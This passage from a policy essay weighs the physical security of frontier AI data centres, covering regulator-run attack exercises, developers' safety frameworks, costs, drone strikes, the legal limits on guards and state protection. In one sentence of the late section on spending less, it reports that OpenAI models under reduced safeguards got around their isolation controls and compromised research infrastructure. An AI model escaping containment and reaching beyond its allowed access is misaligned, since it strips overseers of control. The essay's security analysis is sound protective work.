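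A regulator can make a site take tests it might fail, but the regulator may not stay independent. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision in April to give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios for the current three-year cycle. After that, NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. The staff had proposed a milder change, with two exercises and an option for plants to help develop the scenarios, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Security inspection resources will also be cut by about 50%, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

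The NRC argues that merging its inspection procedures helps inspectors judge how a plant performs, and the commissioners want exercises to focus on learning and correcting weaknesses. A plant that fears punishment does have a reason to hide its problems. Lyman replies that plants running their own tests will have too many chances to bias them in the defenders' favour. He says that the industry proposed much the same arrangement before September 2001, and that the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's test team called it a meaningless rubber stamp. Nobody can yet compare results under the two systems. The experience at Y-12 favours Lyman, because the contractors' self-assessments there concealed the faults that self-run exercises are meant to reveal.

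Independence also requires expertise. The Y-12 knowledge test leaked because DOE's inspectors had sent it to the contractor for comment. They said they did so because federal officials at such sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to review it. The agency in charge of Y-12 blamed one contractor official's misuse of the trusted-agent role rather than its own oversight. Either way, an accreditor without its own specialists will need the site's help to design its tests.

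A developer that builds now could divide the work among three parties. Its security chief would run the component trials and drills and report every result. An outside team, with its own attackers and scenarios the site has not seen, would run the covert-entry tests, planted-device tests and mock attacks. A government official with access to current intelligence would approve the threat statement and decide whether the evidence meets it. Someone senior should also answer for the result. According to GAO, a 2014 law requires the Energy Secretary to certify every year that sites holding key quantities of nuclear material meet DOE's security standards. A developer's chief executive could sign a similar statement.

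### What a judge of the site should ask for

An insurer, a government official or a customer with a great deal at stake should ask to see the following, under whatever secrecy rules the site needs:

- The threat statement, with the name of whoever approved it and a list of the attacks it leaves to the government.
- The calculation for every path into the building, the weakest path, and the source of each delay and detection figure.
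- All component trials and drill times, including the failures and the slowest responses.
- The number of covert-entry attempts, test drives and planted devices, how many the staff missed, and who knew about the tests in advance.
- Reports on mock attacks, including cancelled and inconclusive ones, with the names of those who wrote the scenarios and supplied the attackers.
- Tests of the computers that run the alarms and locks. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the NRC's 61 security findings at power plants in 2025.
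- A log of every camera, sensor and lock that has been out of service, for how long, and what the guards did instead.
- The number of nuisance alarms each operator handles in a shift.
- Open findings from earlier tests, and the results of retests after repairs.
- Changes since the last full test, such as new construction, a new guard company or fewer patrols.
- The terms on which managers and contractors earn bonuses, since Y-12's operator earned part of its fee from a favourable security rating.

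The judge should then visit at night, pick several cameras from the plans and ask an operator to show the live pictures.

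## What it costs and where the state must take over

A customer who asks a leading AI developer for this evidence will mostly get descriptions of its policies. Few companies publicly promise to stop a state attacker, and those that discuss it attach conditions.

### What developers have promised

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of what these frameworks contain is voluntary. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

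Anthropic's framework discusses state attackers in some detail, but its firmest promises do not cover them. Anthropic described the security half of its current ASL-3 protections as a defence against non-state attackers. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, so that even groups backed by leading states could not do much more harm by stealing the weights. Anthropic's separate plan for itself is to complete ambitious security research projects and monitor its internal development of such models closely.

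Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry recommendations, because if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions another justification, which is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

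AI models that can automate the work of large research teams could arrive before the physical security to protect them is in place. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do this work as soon as early 2027. The same update added data centre physical security to a list of improvements, most of which the company aims to finish by July 2027.

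Physical security has also received less attention than other work. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned a small-scale trial of extreme security that would include isolated networks and matching physical controls. In October it reported that it had built the prototype but had not focused on the physical controls. NBC Miami reported an older, more specific pledge by Anthropic to sweep its offices for hidden devices.

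OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 Type II audits, penetration testing and other assessments. Its only sentence on the physical security of the buildings mentions access controls and inspections, and its security section names no attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of another OpenAI policy, had asked the company to name the attackers it plans to withstand and to aim for at least the option of SL5. The Preparedness Framework may change again, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was under way.

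Other developers' frameworks are similar. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, while xAI's framework claimed protection against a motivated non-state attacker.

Outsiders have estimated how secure the companies are, but no published inspection supports the estimates. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3. In the May 2025 FAR.AI talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. IAPS's *After Mythos* is more recent but less specific, and describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

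### The price of the building and its guards

Builders have traditionally spent 1 to 1.5% of the build budget on physical security, according to a rule of thumb in *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association. The figure comes from an illustrative chart rather than a survey, and Dunton notes that many projects now need more. She puts typical spending at 5% or less, and sometimes below 1% for large companies building at scale. She runs a security firm, so she has an interest in higher budgets.

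The build budget leaves out guards' wages, so a share of it is a poor guide to the cost of stopping a state attacker. SCIF-grade construction has no list price because the cost depends on the site, the shielding and the number of openings. The next table therefore uses invented prices for the 100-metre-square hall described earlier, in a building that costs $2 billion without its servers.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
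|---|---|---|
| Hardened, shielded shell | 22,400 square metres at an extra $2,000 each | $45 million, once |
| Response force | Ten people on duty at all times, which takes about 49 employees at $150,000 each | $7.3 million a year |
| Escorts for repairs | 48 hours of escorting a day, which takes about ten employees at $200,000 each | $2 million a year |

Over ten years, these items cost about $138 million, or 7% of the price of the building. The old rule of thumb would have allowed $20 million to $30 million. About two-thirds of the $138 million is spent on people, and a real armed force could cost far more. Y-12, which has many more buildings to protect, planned to spend more than this ten-year total in 2012 alone.

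Market pressure is pushing operators the other way. Dunton reports that a main reason operators buy new security technology is to rely less on on-site guards. Better cameras can replace a guard who watches a fence, but they cannot stop an intruder. She also describes operators who open one part of a campus while builders are still working next door. A site that needs to keep strangers away from its machines might have to give up opening early.

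### The price in research time

Slowing down research may cost more than building the walls. Thiergart and colleagues would cut the whole protected network off from outside networks and ban interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so a researcher could no longer change a line of code there and immediately see the result. New data from outside would go to a separate area for screening, and staff would review suspicious items by hand.

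If such rules made a $5 billion research programme 10% less productive (both figures are invented), they would cost $500 million a year, far more than the shell and guards. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of the productivity loss. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was running work in prototype environments to measure the effect, and planned to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

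Thiergart also described staffing problems in her talk. She considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and thinks the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. AI companies also employ many foreign nationals whom they could not easily replace, and few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She left open whether a developer could continue to serve customers at all under SL5.

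Under the SL5 Task Force's six-month plan, a developer builds the slow items now but postpones most of these costs by imposing the strictest working rules only when the threat justifies them. Suppose the $45 million shell would shorten a later move to SL5 by 24 months, and the owner sees a 25% chance of needing it. Building early pays off if a 24-month delay would cost more than $180 million, or $7.5 million a month. A company with a leading model could easily lose more than that. The main risk is building to the wrong specification, because the standard is still a first draft.

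### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

No affordable wall would have prevented the drone attacks on Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike close to a site in Bahrain had damaged equipment there. It reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

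The attack seriously disrupted two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region. An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power and cooling, so that a fault in one zone should not affect the others. This design protects against fires and power cuts, but an attacker can choose to hit several zones at once. The press reported outages at banks and payment companies, and Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions.

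The strikes made services unavailable, but there were no reports of stolen data. A fence, a vestibule and a fast guard force would have made no difference. Amazon could have reduced the damage with stronger roofs or more spare equipment, but only a government could have shot down the drones or deterred whoever launched them.

### Where nuclear law draws the line

Under a US rule dating from 1967, 10 CFR 50.13, a company applying for a nuclear reactor licence does not have to add design features specifically to withstand attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The rule followed a dispute over a planned reactor at Turkey Point in Florida, whose opponents wanted it to be able to survive an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968, accepting that the country's armed forces were responsible for defending against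 such attacks.

The NRC divided responsibility in a similar way in 2007, when it left active defence against hijacked aircraft to the military and the aviation authorities. But it still required operators to limit the damage. Since 2009, designers of new reactors have had to assess what a large airliner would do to the plant. A data centre owner could assess a drone strike in the same way, starting with the outdoor chillers and transformers.

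Copying the nuclear rule word for word would be a mistake, however, because it excuses operators according to who the attacker is. Foreign governments are the most important attackers at a site holding model weights, yet under that rule a developer could leave out any protection meant specifically for foreign spies. A better rule would divide responsibility by method of attack, as the invented threat statement did. The company would handle theft, bribery, hidden devices and small armed raids, even when a state is behind them, and the government would handle military attacks.

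### What private guards may do

The law also limits how a company can respond to attacks it might be able to stop. US federal law treats drones as aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may be committing a crime. Jamming a drone's radio link is also illegal. Congress has made exceptions for a few federal departments and in December 2025 extended them to trained state and local police, but private companies have no such exception.

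Rules on deadly force vary by US state, but private guards generally have about the same rights as other citizens. They may shoot to prevent imminent death or serious injury, but usually not just to stop a thief from taking property. Guards at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites have wider powers under 10 CFR Part 1047, which permits deadly force when reasonably necessary to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon or certain nuclear materials. No equivalent rule covers model weights, even those that could do great damage if stolen.

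| Attack on a US site | What the owner can do | What needs the state |
|---|---|---|
| Drone overhead | Watch for it with lawful sensors; shelter people and equipment | Jamming it or shooting it down |
| Unarmed thief carrying drives | Lock doors, block vehicles, detain the thief where state law allows | Arrest and pursuit |
| Armed raid | Delay the raiders; defend people's lives; erase the keys | Reinforcements and any pursuit |
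| Recruited insider | Vet from lawful sources; require pairs; search at exits | Intelligence on who has been in contact with foreign services |
| Missile or military drone | Keep spare equipment and distant copies | Air defence and deterrence |

These limits affect the estimated chance that guards would stop a raid. In the earlier example, guards had an 80% chance of winning a confrontation. But if the raiders are unarmed and run for their car, guards who are not allowed to shoot have to block them physically. In that case, vehicle barriers and strong encryption of the drives are worth more than extra firearms.

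### Leaving it to the companies

Some of the work belongs to the developers, who know their own systems and can change them faster than any agency. They also have the money. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have already contributed to the SL5 draft, and RAND's secure inference data centre suggests that at least one kind of site could be built with existing technology. A company that waits for legislation may finish several data centres before the law passes.

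IAPS argues that companies will underinvest in security because part of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and national security. Companies also have to vet their staff without access to intelligence files. Thiergart said in her talk that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together.

A company could strengthen its case by letting the government recheck its staff. If officials examined 59 randomly chosen, privately vetted custodians and found no serious problem that the company had missed, the rate of such misses would probably be below 5%. The company would also need to withstand mock attacks by a team with experience of state operations. If it failed either test, it would have good reason to ask for help.

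### A government standard and shared intelligence

IAPS wants the government to set requirements and share what it knows, while companies continue to own and run the sites. Its report, which draws on 21 experts, recommends a standard that starts with today's best practice and later becomes strict enough to defend against state attackers. Governments could then make compliance a condition of contracts and exports, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers.

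The report also proposes paying for defences that the market neglects. It suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, appoint two new programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. The Commerce Department would identify which data centre components come from China and discourage companies from buying them.

Sharing information about incidents may be the most useful proposal for anyone who has to write a threat statement. Most AI companies do not have to report breaches. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. It is hard for a company to make that judgement, since an intelligence service would try to look like a lone criminal. IAPS wants companies to report both breaches and near misses, and governments to send companies declassified warnings.

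The four recommendations omit state help with vetting, which the SL5 draft considers. In her talk, Thiergart proposed government funding for mock attacks by the intelligence services, and rewards for reaching SL4 or SL5, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

The companies themselves are asking for some of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the threats to model weights.

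A standard could still turn into another checklist. Dunton describes a gate that meets its impact rating but that staff cannot monitor from the control room. She advises owners to accept equipment only after it has performed in a test, which would be a sensible rule for a government standard too. If compliant sites failed mock attacks about as often as non-compliant ones, the standard would not be worth its cost. The case for making the standard compulsory would be much stronger if reports of near misses showed that states were already probing these buildings.

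### Sites under state protection

Defending against some threats in the table requires the state, however good the standard is, which is an argument for the state to protect the most sensitive sites directly. It could do so without owning them. In Britain, armed officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary guard nuclear sites that other organisations run. A similar force at a data centre would have police powers and could call for reinforcements, while the developer continued to run its own machines.

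Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies form a partnership to train frontier models at a few sites with extensive security. He thinks such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than rival company projects or national ones. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Access to scarce AI chips would give companies a reason to join.

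The proposal depends on frontier training remaining so large and expensive that only a few sites can do it. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if developers could spread training across many places or needed much less computing power. He also expects the institutions he describes to take years or decades to build, whereas Anthropic is planning for automated research as early as 2027.

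State control does not guarantee good security. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, and the break-in at Y-12 happened at a government site. A state that guards the building also gains power over the company inside, which may worry foreign customers and employees. The state would also have to process security clearances much faster.

The case for state protection would be stronger if physical operations against AI sites were confirmed, or if a model existed whose theft could change a military balance. A pilot that gave foreign engineers security clearance within weeks would remove one of the main practical objections.

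### The case for spending less

A state has cheaper ways to get a model's abilities than breaking into a building, so an owner who spends heavily on physical security may be guarding against the wrong attack. Suppose a state has a 30% chance each year of stealing the weights over the network and an independent 5% chance of stealing them by breaking into the building (both figures are invented). The combined risk is 33.5% a year. Halving the physical risk reduces it to about 31.8%, while halving the network risk reduces it to about 19.3%.

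Recent experience supports this order of priorities. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, a breach that physical barriers would not have prevented.

An attacker may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, which it can collect as an ordinary customer. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Security* news page carried a post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Ideas can leak too. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Prosecutors said he had uploaded files to a personal cloud account, so an exit search would not have caught him.

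Open-weight models also limit what a thief gains. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If the gap is that short, a two-year operation to steal one model makes little sense, though lasting access to the site would give the attacker each new model as it appeared.

Thiergart answers that sabotage matters more when rivals are close. If two countries were racing to automate AI research, each could gain by delaying the other, and a few lost weeks might decide the outcome. A free model of similar quality does not help a developer whose machines have stopped working. This argument justifies protecting power, cooling and hardware integrity, but not necessarily every measure against theft.

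Physical security also matters more as companies improve their network security. If the network risk in the example fell from 30% to 4%, the combined risk would be 8.8%, and halving the physical risk would remove more than a quarter of it. The case for spending more on physical security would be stronger if a state were confirmed to have used a hidden device or a recruited technician at an AI data centre, or if the gap between open and closed models widened. Until then, a developer that prefers restraint could put most of its money into network security and still buy a site with enough land for a hardened hall.
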